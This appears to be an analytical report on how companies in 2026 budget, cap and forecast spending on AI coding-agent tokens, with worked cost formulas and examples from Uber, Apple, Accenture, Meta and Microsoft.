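| Uber | Reported June 2026 | $1,500 a month | Each person, for each coding tool | Individual request |
| Workday, Stripe | Reported June 2026 | About $2,000 a month | Each employee | Unknown |
| Large US airline | Reported June 2026 | Part of the project's expected revenue | Each project | Unknown |
| Tesla | Reported July 2026 | $200 a week (about $870 a month) | Each employee | Unknown |
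| Microsoft | July 2026 | Target, amount undisclosed | Each division | Unknown |
| Microsoft, Cloud and AI | Reported October 2026 | About $10,000 a month, down from $100,000 | Most individuals | Unknown |
| Accenture | 1 October 2026 | $29 a month from central funds | Each person on the standard plan | A project or team pays |
| Apple | October 2026 | $200 a day, down from $300 (about $4,200 a month, down from $6,300) | Some engineers | Exemption from senior leaders |
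| Meta | Reported November 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | October 2026 | No published amount | Guidance for engineers and managers | Unknown |

The Information's *Tesla Limits Engineer AI Spending, Microsoft to Cut 4,800 Jobs* (2026) reports Tesla's limit. Amazon's position is less clear than the others'. In its October guidance, Amazon asked managers to look at results but did not set a spending limit. The Next Web, however, lists Amazon among the companies that have introduced some form of throttling or made spending visible to staff.

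The 100-step agent run priced earlier costs about $1.64 on Claude Opus 5.5 if the cache works. At that price, Accenture's $29 limit pays for about 18 runs a month, fewer than one per working day, while Uber's $1,500 limit pays for about 900 on each tool.

A company can also start from what extra tokens are worth. On the JetBrains figures, each doubling of an engineer's token bill adds roughly $2,500 of work a month, if the extra tokens really cause the extra commits. With a monthly bill of *T* dollars, one more dollar then brings in

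2,500 ÷ (*T* × ln 2) ≈ 3,600 ÷ *T* dollars.

Each additional dollar spent on tokens pays for itself until the bill reaches about $3,600 a month. The uncertainty in the JetBrains result gives a range of about $700 to $9,000, which includes most of the engineering limits in the table. The estimate treats commits as a measure of value and excludes the cost of review, so it can show that $29 is probably too low for a full-time programmer but not whether $1,500 is better than $2,000.

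### What a hard cap saves

A hard cap stops access until the next period or until somebody grants an exception. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, most of whom spend little on AI, and introduces a hard cap of $1,500 a month.

| Employees | Each spends per month | Total | Total with the cap | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $15,000 | $185,000 |
| 90 | $2,000 | $180,000 | $135,000 | $45,000 |
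| 900 | $150 | $135,000 | $135,000 | $0 |
| Total: 1,000 | | $515,000 | $285,000 | $230,000 |

The cap reduces the bill by 45%, and 80% of the saving comes from ten people. The company gains only if the use the cap prevents was worth less than $230,000. Before the cap takes effect, somebody has to find out what those ten people were using their tokens for, which takes a few conversations.

If nobody can find out, the JetBrains estimate offers a rough substitute. Cutting a person's spending from $20,000 to $1,500 would save $18,500 and lose about $9,300 of work, so the cap is worthwhile for the heaviest users. Cutting it from $2,000 to $1,500 would save only $500 and lose about $1,000 of work. Across the company, a $1,500 cap would save $230,000 and lose about $187,000 of work, a net gain of $43,000. A $3,600 cap would save $164,000 and lose only $62,000 of work, a net gain of $102,000, and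 would not affect 990 people.

The calculation assumes that everyone benefits equally from each doubling, which can't be true of ten people with such unusual habits. Some may have an agent stuck in a loop, and others may be automating a task for a whole department.

A lower cap saves money only on people who were spending more than the new limit. eWeek's *Apple Reportedly Cuts Engineers’ AI Spending Cap by 33%* (2026) notes that Apple's cut from $300 to $200 a day makes no difference to an engineer who spends $150. An engineer who spends $250 would have to cut back by $50. Some Apple employees told Gurman that few of their colleagues used the full $300, so the change may save much less than a third.

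### Soft limits

Going over a soft limit leads to an alert or a conversation, but access continues. Huang and colleagues describe a cybersecurity company that sets limits of $800 a month for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff. Data scientists get the most because they work with larger datasets. When someone goes over their limit, their manager is told and talks to them.

Huang and colleagues consider this the most mature approach. It lets the manager ask what the tokens were for before deciding whether the spending should stop. But it relies on managers who have time to ask and know enough to judge the answer, and it doesn't stop an agent that goes wrong outside working hours.

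A company can use a soft limit and a hard cap together. In the example, a soft limit of $1,500 would lead to about 100 conversations with users in the first month, and a hard cap of $5,000 would limit spending by any one account. The company might decide that most of the 90 moderately heavy users don't need to change their usage and focus on the other ten.

TechRadar's *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude* (2026) calls the $29 a soft limit because projects and teams can pay for more, but it works as a hard cap for an employee whose project doesn't pay for more.

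### Alerts and exceptions

An alert that goes out when somebody has used 80% of a budget may come too late. A better one projects the month's total from the pace so far:

projected spending = spending so far ÷ working days so far × working days in the month.

At the aerospace manufacturer with the $250 limit, some heavy users ran out in four days. They were spending more than $60 a day, which would come to about $1,300 over a month of 21 working days. This formula would have flagged them on the first day.

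A sudden spike in token use needs a separate alert, because it may mean an agent is malfunctioning. The system should compare each account's current use with its recent use, since a fixed threshold would flag the same heavy users every day and people would learn to ignore the alerts. The first message should go to the person who started the agent, who can usually stop it fastest. If that person doesn't respond, the gateway can pause the account until they confirm the use is deliberate, as Shopify does.

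The data must be recent for any of this to work. The Microsoft employee who spent $28,000 in 28 days averaged $1,000 a day. If the figures arrived two days late, a stuck agent spending at that rate would cost $2,000 before anyone noticed.

Uber and Apple both grant exceptions. Uber considers requests case by case, and every employee has a dashboard that shows how close they are to the limit. Apple sends requests to senior leaders. That probably discourages frivolous requests, but senior leaders are far from the work and may take days to answer.

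Approving requests also costs money. If an employee and a manager each spend half an hour on a request, that hour costs about $145 at the assumed $25,000 a month per employee. It makes no sense to spend that much deciding on a request for $50 of tokens. A company could let direct managers approve small amounts in one step and ask for a written case only above, say, $1,000. Each exception should also have an end date, or temporary increases will become permanent.

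Exceptions to a standard budget can account for more spending than the standard budget itself. Huang and colleagues describe a travel technology company with 1,500 employees that spends a little under $10 million a year on AI. Most staff have a budget of $200 a month, but some have tens of thousands of dollars, depending on role and seniority. Even if all 1,500 spent $200 every month, the total would be $3.6 million a year. More than $6 million a year must come from spending above the standard budget, so the company would learn more by examining a few dozen large allowances than by lowering the default.

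### How budgets go wrong

The aerospace manufacturer's monthly budgets ran out in four days partly because it set one low amount for everyone. At first, heavy users couldn't ask for more and had to wait for the next month, but the company has since begun accepting requests. Shorter budget periods also reduce the wait. Someone who runs out on a Tuesday waits until the following week at Tesla and until the next day at Apple. But a daily limit doesn't suit uneven work. An engineer who needs $800 of tokens on one day and none for the rest of the week would exceed Apple's $200 daily limit, even though that limit allows $1,000 over five days. A weekly allowance with some carry-over would avoid long waits and accommodate uneven work.

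Token limits also push people toward unmetered tools. Many companies' Microsoft 365 subscriptions include unlimited use of the standard Copilot chatbot. Some employees draft and work out their ideas there before using metered tokens on Claude or Codex, according to Huang and colleagues, who call this gaming the system. This may be good for the company if the chatbot does the job at no extra cost. It is a problem when people lose an hour using a worse tool to save two dollars, or when they put company data into a personal account. The remedy is to record use of every approved tool, including those without a per-token charge, and to ask staff what they switched to. Uber's per-tool limit has a similar weakness, since an engineer who runs out in one tool can continue in another. A single budget across all tools would prevent this.

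A cap can also stop useful work. One Accenture employee told 404 Media that Claude Code had been integral to building a product for clients, and some colleagues had been using more than $1,000 of tokens a month. Accenture's Premium plan includes $250 a week, about 37 times the standard allowance, so many heavy users are trying to move to it. In October, Goldman Sachs took Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools away from most of its bankers and traders and kept them mainly for its roughly 12,000 engineers, according to SMARTmania. Three months earlier, its head of technology had praised prototypes that non-technical staff made with such tools. Goldman reviewed productivity and risk first and may have had good reasons, but removing access by job title also stops any banker who has a useful prototype.

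When the budget runs out, a company can avoid cutting users off by letting an agent finish its current task and then switching the user to a cheaper model. It can also approve projects in advance, so that a team expecting a heavy month doesn't have to stop halfway through to explain its usage.

The opposite problem is that people may spend their whole budget in case they get less next time. None of the accounts of token budgets reports this directly, and Apple's experience is some evidence against it, since few engineers used their full $300 a day. But Salesforce staff did aim for a visible minimum and for the team average, so an amount can become a target if people think their managers expect them to use it. Letting unused budgets expire would add to the temptation. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* reports that some of Anthropic's credits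 for agents expire each month without rolling over. A company can let teams carry unspent money forward, and it can base next year's budget on planned work instead of last year's spending. It should also tell staff that they don't have to use the full amount.

### Reviewing the limit

A dollar limit buys a different number of tokens whenever prices change. With the token mix that SyFI measured in real coding sessions, Uber's $1,500 would have bought about 1.7 billion tokens at the spring prices for Opus 4.6. At the late-2026 prices for Opus 5.5, it buys about 3 billion. A limit that was tight in June may therefore restrain few people by December. New agents that use more tokens per task make the same limit tighter.

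Within weeks of its October reduction, Apple was considering further cuts, to $100 a day for some engineering teams and as little as $25 for some others. Before a company makes a second cut, it should check how many people reached the first limit, how many asked for more, and what people were working on when they had to stop. If hardly anyone reached the first limit, a lower one will save little until it begins to interrupt ordinary work.

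The company could also test the limit by taking the people near it, doubling the budgets of a random half for three months and comparing what the two groups deliver. If the group with the larger budgets delivers no more than the other, the limit has little effect on their output.

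## Lowering the cost of each task

A budget limits total spending on AI, but a company can also try to get the same work done for less. It can choose cheaper models, send them less text, stop agents that are making no progress, or run models on its own machines. Any of these can cost more than it saves if the work gets worse, because people then have to check and redo more of it.

### Cost per accepted task

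A fair comparison has to include failed attempts and the time people spend checking:

cost per accepted task = (cost per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the share of attempts that pass the check. If half pass, the company pays for an average of two attempts for each usable result.

Suppose a strong model costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a cheap one costs $1 and succeeds 50% of the time.

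| | Strong model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per accepted task, tokens only | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost per accepted task, with $10 of checking per attempt | $17.50 | $22.00 |

The cheap model costs less in tokens, but it needs more attempts and therefore more checks. If each check costs more than $4, the cheap model costs more overall. For an employee who costs $25,000 a month, as assumed earlier, $4 covers less than two minutes of work, so the cheap model makes sense mainly where automated tests do nearly all the checking.

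The formula assumes that checks catch every bad result and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, some defects get through and cost more later, and a weak model may fail at a hard task however often it tries.

### Prices and default models

The table compares list prices from autumn 2026, in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows the cost of the earlier example, a 100-step agent run with 50,000 tokens of context and 20,000 tokens of output, assuming the cache works and only Anthropic charges extra for storage.

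| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 100-step run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $3.18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $2.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.64 |
| Meta Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.80 |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 | not given | $4.25 | $6.34 without caching |

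The Claude and GPT prices come from the providers. The Muse Wonder prices come from Journal du Net's *Muse Code*, which describes them as similar to those of Google's Gemini 4. The Muse Spark prices are from early September, as reported in Tunguz's *The Ads Model for Prompts Vertically Integrates AI* (2026). Muse Spark has the lowest input price in the table, but without a discount for cached text, an agent run would cost nearly four times as much on it as on Opus 5.5. Meta also offers a version at $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output to customers who let it train on their data, a condition many companies won't accept for confidential code.

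Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. Journal du Net planted five bugs in a small Python library and asked two agents to find them. Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, and Meta's rival Muse Code both fixed all five in about 19 minutes. They read a similar number of tokens, but Claude Code wrote 163,000 and Muse Code wrote 65,000. Output accounted for more than half of Claude Code's $6 bill.

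Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found a similar difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with tests that show whether a fix works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task, on average, than GPT-5. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens of the eight models and solved the fewest tasks. All eight are now old, but a company can run the same comparison on its own tasks with current models. The software around the model also affects cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* cites research in which the cost of a merged feature varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs running the same model.

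Some companies have saved money by changing the default model. Huang and colleagues describe a travel technology company that switched all staff from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet but let anyone select Opus. An aerospace manufacturer turned off Opus 4.8 and fast mode altogether. Leaving the stronger model available is safer, since people can still choose it for difficult work. In the invented example, checking each attempt costs $10, and the strong model costs $4 per attempt and has an 80% acceptance rate. A model that costs $2 per attempt needs an acceptance rate of at least 69% to break even with it.

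### Trying a small model first

A company can give each task to a small model first and call a large one only if the small one fails. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, using GLM-4.7-Flash and the much larger GLM-4.7, both open-weight models that anyone can download and run. They recorded how each model did on SWE-bench Verified. The small model solved 62% of the easy tasks but only 2% of the hard ones, while the large model solved 77% and 36%, respectively.

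On the 466 tasks with complete records for both models, trying the small model first would have cut computing time from 2,585 to 2,160 GPU-hours, or by 16.4%. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) On easy tasks the saving was 33.5%. The share of tasks solved did not fall, but the average task took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6, because the large model started from scratch whenever the small one failed. The approach therefore suits background work better than work somebody is waiting for. A router that knew each task's difficulty in advance would have raised the overall saving only to 17.9%.

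These savings depend on checking being free. In the simulation, the benchmark's own tests detected the small model's failures, but a company fixing a new bug usually has no such tests. Suppose the strong model in the invented example can solve everything the cheap one can. Trying the cheap model first then lowers the token cost per accepted task from $5 to $3.75. But if each attempt also needs $10 of checking, trying the cheap model first raises the full cost from $17.50 to $22.50. It saves money only if a check costs less than $2.

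*Scrouting* (Mukunda NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving. A small model first explores the code and writes about a page of notes on which files matter, how to reproduce the bug and what it has already tried. The system tests the claimed reproduction and deletes it if it doesn't reproduce the bug. A router then picks one of four larger models to fix the bug. The system solved 159 of 266 tasks at $0.23 per solved task, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 158 at $1.27 each.

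Always giving the notes to the cheapest of the four models worked equally well, so the saving came from the notes, not the router. Most of the researchers work for SuperAGI, the company behind the system. If checking cost $10 per attempt, the 82% saving on tokens would shrink to about 6% per accepted task.

Routing a task from its description alone is harder, because the description often doesn't reveal whether a bug is a typo or requires changes throughout a program. In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model works for three steps before a trained predictor decides whether to start again with a stronger one. The paper scores routers on a scale where 0 is no better than assigning tasks at random and 1 matches the strong model's results at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the system scored 0.78, compared with about 0.63 for a version that used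 only the description.

Switching models in the middle of a task can wipe out the saving, because the new model has nothing in its cache. In the 100-step example, each step on Opus 5.5 costs about 1.4 cents. Handing one step to GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about 10 cents, because Sol would read all 50,000 tokens at the full price. If Sol kept the task, it would need 13 more steps to recover the difference. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) derives a general rule that switching for a single step saves money only if the cheap model's full input price is lower than the strong model's cached price.

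### Reusing and trimming context

Caching makes the 100-step run about 12 times cheaper, so a company should check that caching works before trying anything more complicated. Each request should begin with the instructions and tool descriptions that stay the same and end with anything that changes.

Longer storage can save money when people often pause. On Opus 5.5, storing 50,000 tokens for an hour instead of five minutes costs 15 cents more, whether or not anyone returns. It saves 24 cents each time somebody returns after the five-minute copy would have expired but within the hour.

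Deleting old text from the context makes every later request shorter, but the provider then charges the uncached price once more for everything after the deletion, as *Context Has a Price* (2026) points out. On Opus 5.5, storing a token costs $5 per million and rereading it costs $0.20. If an agent deletes *r* tokens that have *k* tokens after them, the deletion pays for itself only if the task has more than

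24 × *k* ÷ *r*

steps left. Deleting 20,000 tokens from the middle of a transcript, with another 20,000 after them, therefore takes 24 steps to break even. Deleting text near the end pays off much sooner.

Cutting tokens saves less money than the token counts suggest. In *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), methods that used about 40% fewer tokens on SWE-bench lowered the bill by only 5% to 29%. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, some methods that used about a third as many tokens cost more than deleting nothing. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) also found that deletion raised costs, partly because agents took extra steps.

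*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which trimming tools' output raised the bill. The main comparison covered 2,908 billed runs of Claude Code on 103 tasks. Tool output accounted for only about 3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could have saved little more than 1%. Trimming also caused errors. In some runs, it shortened a list of search results before another command counted them, so the agent got the wrong number without any warning.

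Those runs averaged only about 4.5 steps, which left little old text to remove. Kumar analyzed 600 longer runs, with medians of 60 to 134 steps depending on the model and agent program. Shrinking every tool result to a twentieth of its size would have saved 48% to 60% if it had cost nothing and had not reduced quality. More realistic methods saved 11% to 19% at their most aggressive settings, and cutting off long results saved as much as paying a cheap model to summarize them. Kumar also cites AgentDiet, which shortens only a recent part of the transcript and so keeps most of the cache. It lowered total costs by 21% to 36%.

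The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost between Kumar's runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of tool results explained 4%. Some of the effect of step count is automatic, since every step adds to the cost, but the gap suggests looking for unnecessary steps before trimming text.

### Stopping agents sooner

Many agents keep working after they have solved the problem. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In the median successful run, 54% of Claude Haiku 5.5's steps came after its first correct fix, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Luna. Across the models and benchmarks examined in detail, 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct fix later broke it and failed.

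A company couldn't cut all of those steps. Agents spent about half or more of them on verification, such as running tests, and couldn't see the hidden tests that showed the fix was correct. An agent that skipped verification would leave more checking to people.

Repetition is a safer reason to stop a run. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times with each model and found that the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The expensive runs viewed and edited the same files more often, and success rates stopped improving beyond a moderate cost. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends the agent a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) adds a second check, in which a model reads a summary of the agent's last 24 actions and judges whether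 the agent is stuck. The model is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.

Early stopping has produced modest savings. In *DynSTEER* (2026), it avoided 8.4% of steps on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, and 17.7% on ToolSandbox, which tests how agents use tools. Stopping too readily can also raise costs. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared letting agents finish with restarting those that seemed likely to fail. In 216 of 224 settings, letting them finish solved more tasks at a lower average token cost.

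Whether to continue an attempt should depend on the remaining cost, not on what the agent has already spent. In the invented example, starting over with the strong model would cost $5 on average per accepted result. If the current attempt needs another $2 to finish, continuing is worthwhile on token costs alone when its chance of success is above 40%.

### Meta's move to MetaCode and Muse Code

Meta has tried to lower its costs by replacing outside tools with its own. MetaCode is for internal use only, while Muse Code also competes with Claude Code for outside customers. Muse Code launched in beta in August 2026 (Engadget, *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*).

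Asianet Newsable, relaying The Information, reports that the number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 earlier in the year to about 30,000 by the autumn. MetaCode had more than 30,000 users by then. The Free Press Journal, citing the same report, attributes the fall mostly to Meta encouraging staff to use its own tools.

The spring layoffs also removed some users. Meta was cutting 8,000 people, so even if all of them had used Claude Code, the layoffs would explain only about 27% of the fall.

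Cost was one motive for the move, since Meta expected to spend billions of dollars on internal AI use in 2026. The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex* reports that Meta also feared output from those tools would end up in its own models' training data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing systems, and an internal memo warned of serious disputes with partner companies. Meta paused some work with the outside models. These restrictions applied to engineers in its applied AI division, as Mann reported, so they can't explain most of the fall across the company.

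Meta also wanted its engineers' help improving its models. It asked thousands of them to use MetaCode in their daily work and submit at least one code change a week, The Information reports. Meta encouraged them to correct the model's mistakes and planned to train its next model on the corrections. That gives Meta a reason to prefer MetaCode even where Claude Code would be cheaper or better for the task.

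Halving the number of users doesn't necessarily halve the bill. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of agent users accounted for 79% of the tokens. If Meta's use followed the same pattern, losing the lightest half of its users would have cut its Claude Code bill by less than 21%, while losing the heaviest half would have cut it by more than 79%.

Microsoft has similarly steered staff to its own GitHub Copilot. It had been on course to spend $1 billion in 2026 on internal use of Anthropic's models but has since cut that projection by about a third, according to a report by The Information, relayed by The Free Press Journal.

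### What in-house tokens cost

When employees use Meta's own models, no outside supplier sends a bill for the tokens, but Meta still pays for chips, buildings, electricity and the engineers who keep the system running. The cost per million tokens is

hourly cost of a server ÷ millions of tokens it processes per hour.

Suppose a server with eight GPUs costs $24 an hour to own and run. With SyFI's token mix, Opus 5.5 costs about $0.50 per million tokens at list price. To match that price, the server has to process 48 million tokens an hour, including cached ones. If it is idle half the time, for instance while most staff are asleep, the cost per token doubles.

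At 48 million tokens an hour each, about 2,100 such servers would take a month to process the 73.7 trillion tokens on Meta's dashboard. Meta could otherwise use those servers to train models or serve paying Muse customers. If it is short of chips, the cost of internal use is the value of that other work, which may be higher than the cost of running the servers. Charging an internal price per token would make teams aware of this cost and discourage them from treating in-house models as free.

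In-house models also have to produce acceptable work. Journal du Net found that Muse Code was as good as Claude Code at fixing bugs but poor at designing a web page, and that it very often needed its actions approved by hand. In the invented example, where checking each attempt costs $10, even a model with free tokens would need at least 57% of its attempts accepted to match the strong model's cost of $17.50 per accepted task.

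## Forecasting the bill once limits are in place

A company that limits AI use still has to estimate next year's bill. Limits make the estimate easier, but most employees spend well below them, so the bill can keep growing. At one point in 2026, Meta projected that it could spend as much as $10 billion a year on Anthropic's models alone.

### Four factors

A month's spending is the product of four numbers:

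spending = active users × tasks per user × tokens per task × blended price per token

The equation is true by definition if each factor is an average over the whole company. It is useful because the factors change for different reasons. Hiring and access rules change the number of users, while better agents lead people to delegate more and longer tasks. The blended price depends on list prices, which models people use and how much input comes from the cache.

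Here is an invented company in two successive years.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 500 | 800 | × 1.6 |
| Tasks per user per month | 40 | 60 | × 1.5 |
| Tokens per task | 5 million | 10 million | × 2 |
| Blended price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.50 | × 0.5 |
| Monthly bill | $100,000 | $240,000 | × 2.4 |

The price halves, but the company uses 4.8 times as many tokens, so the bill more than doubles. The bill would have stayed at $100,000 only if the price had fallen by 79%.

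Meta expects something similar with Muse, its own AI product. According to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said in October that total serving costs would rise even though Meta expected to make its computing more than ten times as cost-efficient over the next year. If each use costs a tenth as much, the total rises only if use grows more than tenfold.

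One change can also affect several factors. If a new model costs 20% less per token but its tokenizer produces 35% more tokens from the same text, the bill rises by 8%.

Forecasting errors multiply. If users, tasks per user and tokens per task are each 25% above plan, the bill is nearly double the forecast. For a bill three to four times the forecast, like Uber's, each would need to be only 44% to 59% above plan, even if prices were as expected.

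This may partly explain why so few companies forecast well. In a survey of nearly 400 businesses, only 11% could accurately forecast their AI spending, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Free Press Journal, whose summary gives no threshold for accuracy. The Journal attributed the difficulty to AI behaving more like a human worker than ordinary software, because it acts, makes decisions and makes mistakes.

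### Forecasting under a cap

The maximum bill under a cap is usually a poor forecast of the actual bill. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 employees and a monthly cap of $1,500 per employee, the bill could have reached $1.5 million but was $285,000, because 900 people spent only $150 each.

Suppose everyone at that company now wants to use twice as many tokens.

| Employees | Would spend without a cap, each | Total with the cap | Total with the cap if demand doubles |
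|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 90 | $2,000 | $135,000 | $135,000 |
| 900 | $150 | $135,000 | $270,000 |
| Total: 1,000 | | $285,000 | $420,000 |

The bill rises by 47% instead of 100%, and all of the increase comes from the light users. So once a cap is in place, the forecast depends mainly on people who have barely started using agents.

A cap also reduces the savings from a price cut. If prices halve and demand stays at its original level, the bill falls by only 39%, to $172,500, because the ten heaviest users still want $10,000 of tokens each and hit the cap. Spending through exceptions needs its own line in the forecast, since the cap doesn't limit it.

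A company that meters its token use can compare each factor with the forecast every month. If the number of tasks is higher than expected, people are probably finding more work for agents. If tokens per task have jumped, a new model or an agent stuck in a loop may be the cause. An unexpected rise in the blended price may mean that the cache has stopped working.

### Meta's bill from Anthropic

The $10 billion projection comes from an August 2026 New York Times report, reprinted in The Business Times as *Meta took aim at Anthropic*. Two people familiar with the matter said Meta had made the projection internally. That is about $833 million a month. Meta had since cut some of its spending but was still paying Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars a month. Both companies declined to comment.

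The projected bill of $833 million would cover about 970 trillion tokens at the spring prices for Opus 4.6, assuming the token mix that SyFI measured in coding sessions. That is 13 times the higher spring count from Meta's dashboard. About 60,000 Meta employees were using Claude Code early in the year. If they accounted for the whole dashboard count, each used the equivalent of about 250 agent runs of 5 million tokens a month. The bill would reach $833 million if, for example, they made five times as many runs and each run used 2.6 times as many tokens.

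Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing put an upper limit on what Meta can have paid it. No customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Revenue for those nine months was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Meta therefore paid at most $3.3 billion, an average of $369 million a month. At $833 million a month, it would have reached that maximum in about four months.

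Many customers buy Claude through a cloud provider. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that such sales made up 48% of revenue in the first half of the year. If Anthropic had counted those three companies as the customers for everything they resold, at least one would have exceeded 10% of revenue. In its filing, Anthropic apparently counts the companies that use the models as the customers, so the 10% limit should apply to Meta whether it bought access directly or through a cloud provider.

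SemiAnalysis's estimate that Meta accounted for 3 to 5% of Anthropic's revenue fits the reported spending after the cuts. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter, so Meta's share would be $170 million to $283 million a month.

The same share gives a much lower figure for the spring. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $19 billion in March to about $30 billion in April, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. At the March rate, Meta's 3 to 5% share is $48 million to $79 million a month. The dashboard month was mostly March, so this range is consistent with the estimate of roughly $60 million at list price and makes the $221 million headline figure look too high. This comparison assumes that Meta's share was about the same in March as when SemiAnalysis published its estimate in June.

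Alberto suggests that Meta alone may have driven Anthropic's jump in revenue. Meta would have had to increase its monthly spending by more than $900 million between March and April. It would then have had to cut back within about two months to stay under the 10% limit while still paying hundreds of millions a month in August. The dashboard shows no sign of spending on that scale.

### Employee use and product development

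Meta's bill may cover much more than employees' everyday use. Four people told the Times that Meta had used Claude to power and test Hatch, its planned personal agent. The Times doesn't say how much of the bill came from Hatch.

Product work could be a large part of the bill, judging by its size. "Hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million a month, or $3,300 for each of 60,000 Claude Code users. Spread over the 30,000 who remained by the autumn, it would be $6,700 each. Both figures are many times Anthropic's average of $150 to $250 per developer. Meta's staff may have used far more than other companies' developers, but automated product tests can also consume many tokens without an employee starting each run.

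A company should forecast employee use and product use separately. Employee use depends on headcount and working habits, and a personal cap can limit it. Product use depends on the number of tests before launch and the number of customers afterwards. Product use can also disappear from a supplier's invoice all at once if the product stops using that supplier's models. If Meta moved Hatch to its own models, its payments to Anthropic would fall, but it would need more of its own servers.

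### Meta's 2026 results

Outside tokens had become a noticeable expense for Meta by the second quarter. Notes on its July earnings call from Longport and VectorShift both list third-party AI token costs among the reasons expenses grew by 55%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports total expenses of $42.03 billion, so they had risen by about $15 billion in a year. Token payments of $200 million a month would account for 4% of that rise, and $833 million a month for 17%. Payments of $64 million a month would account for little more than 1%, which would hardly be worth mentioning, so Meta was probably spending well above the spring estimate by then.

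Meta (2026) reported third-quarter costs of $51.6 billion, up 68% from a year earlier, or 36% excluding a $9.9 billion legal charge. These totals also include pay and data centers, so they can't show whether the token bill fell. Headcount fell nearly 12%, from 75,472 at the end of June to 66,775 at the end of September. But Meta had announced most of those job cuts in May, and many of those employees had probably stopped using its AI tools before Meta removed them from the headcount.

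### Two predictions for the third quarter

In June 2026, forecasters disagreed about whether budgets like Meta's would hurt the AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned that Anthropic was especially exposed because it relied heavily on business customers. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, said "tokenmaxxing" was giving way to "tokenminimizing". According to 张, he expected Anthropic and OpenAI to earn less in the third quarter than in the second. On 30 June, Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that they saw no material risk to AI budgets in the second half of the year and expected both companies' sales of model access to keep growing at their current monthly pace.

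| Company | Second-quarter revenue | Third-quarter revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion | 47% |
| OpenAI | about $6.7 billion | $10 billion | nearly 50% |

Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports an operating loss of $10.1 billion at a margin of −150%, which implies that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion.

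Marcus was wrong about both companies. He was right that some large customers would cut back, but their cuts were small compared with the growth elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, cut a third, or about $333 million, from its projected 2026 spending on internal use of Claude Code, the Claude models in its Copilot products and Claude Mythos, according to The Free Press Journal. Even if the whole cut had fallen in the third quarter, it would have equaled about 6% of Anthropic's increase in revenue.

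Meanwhile, thousands of other companies were spending more. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were, in total, spending about nine times as much. A forecast that their spending would double would have been far too low.

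Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because usage grew much faster than prices fell.

SemiAnalysis predicted the right direction but probably overestimated the pace. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter, and the third-quarter increase was a fifth smaller in dollars. The price cuts explain less than half of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the prediction covered only sales of model access, while the revenue figures also include subscriptions.

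OpenAI's revenue growth did slow in the autumn. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. People familiar with the matter blamed this largely on the lackluster debut of GPT-6.2. Even so, $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than OpenAI took in during the third quarter.

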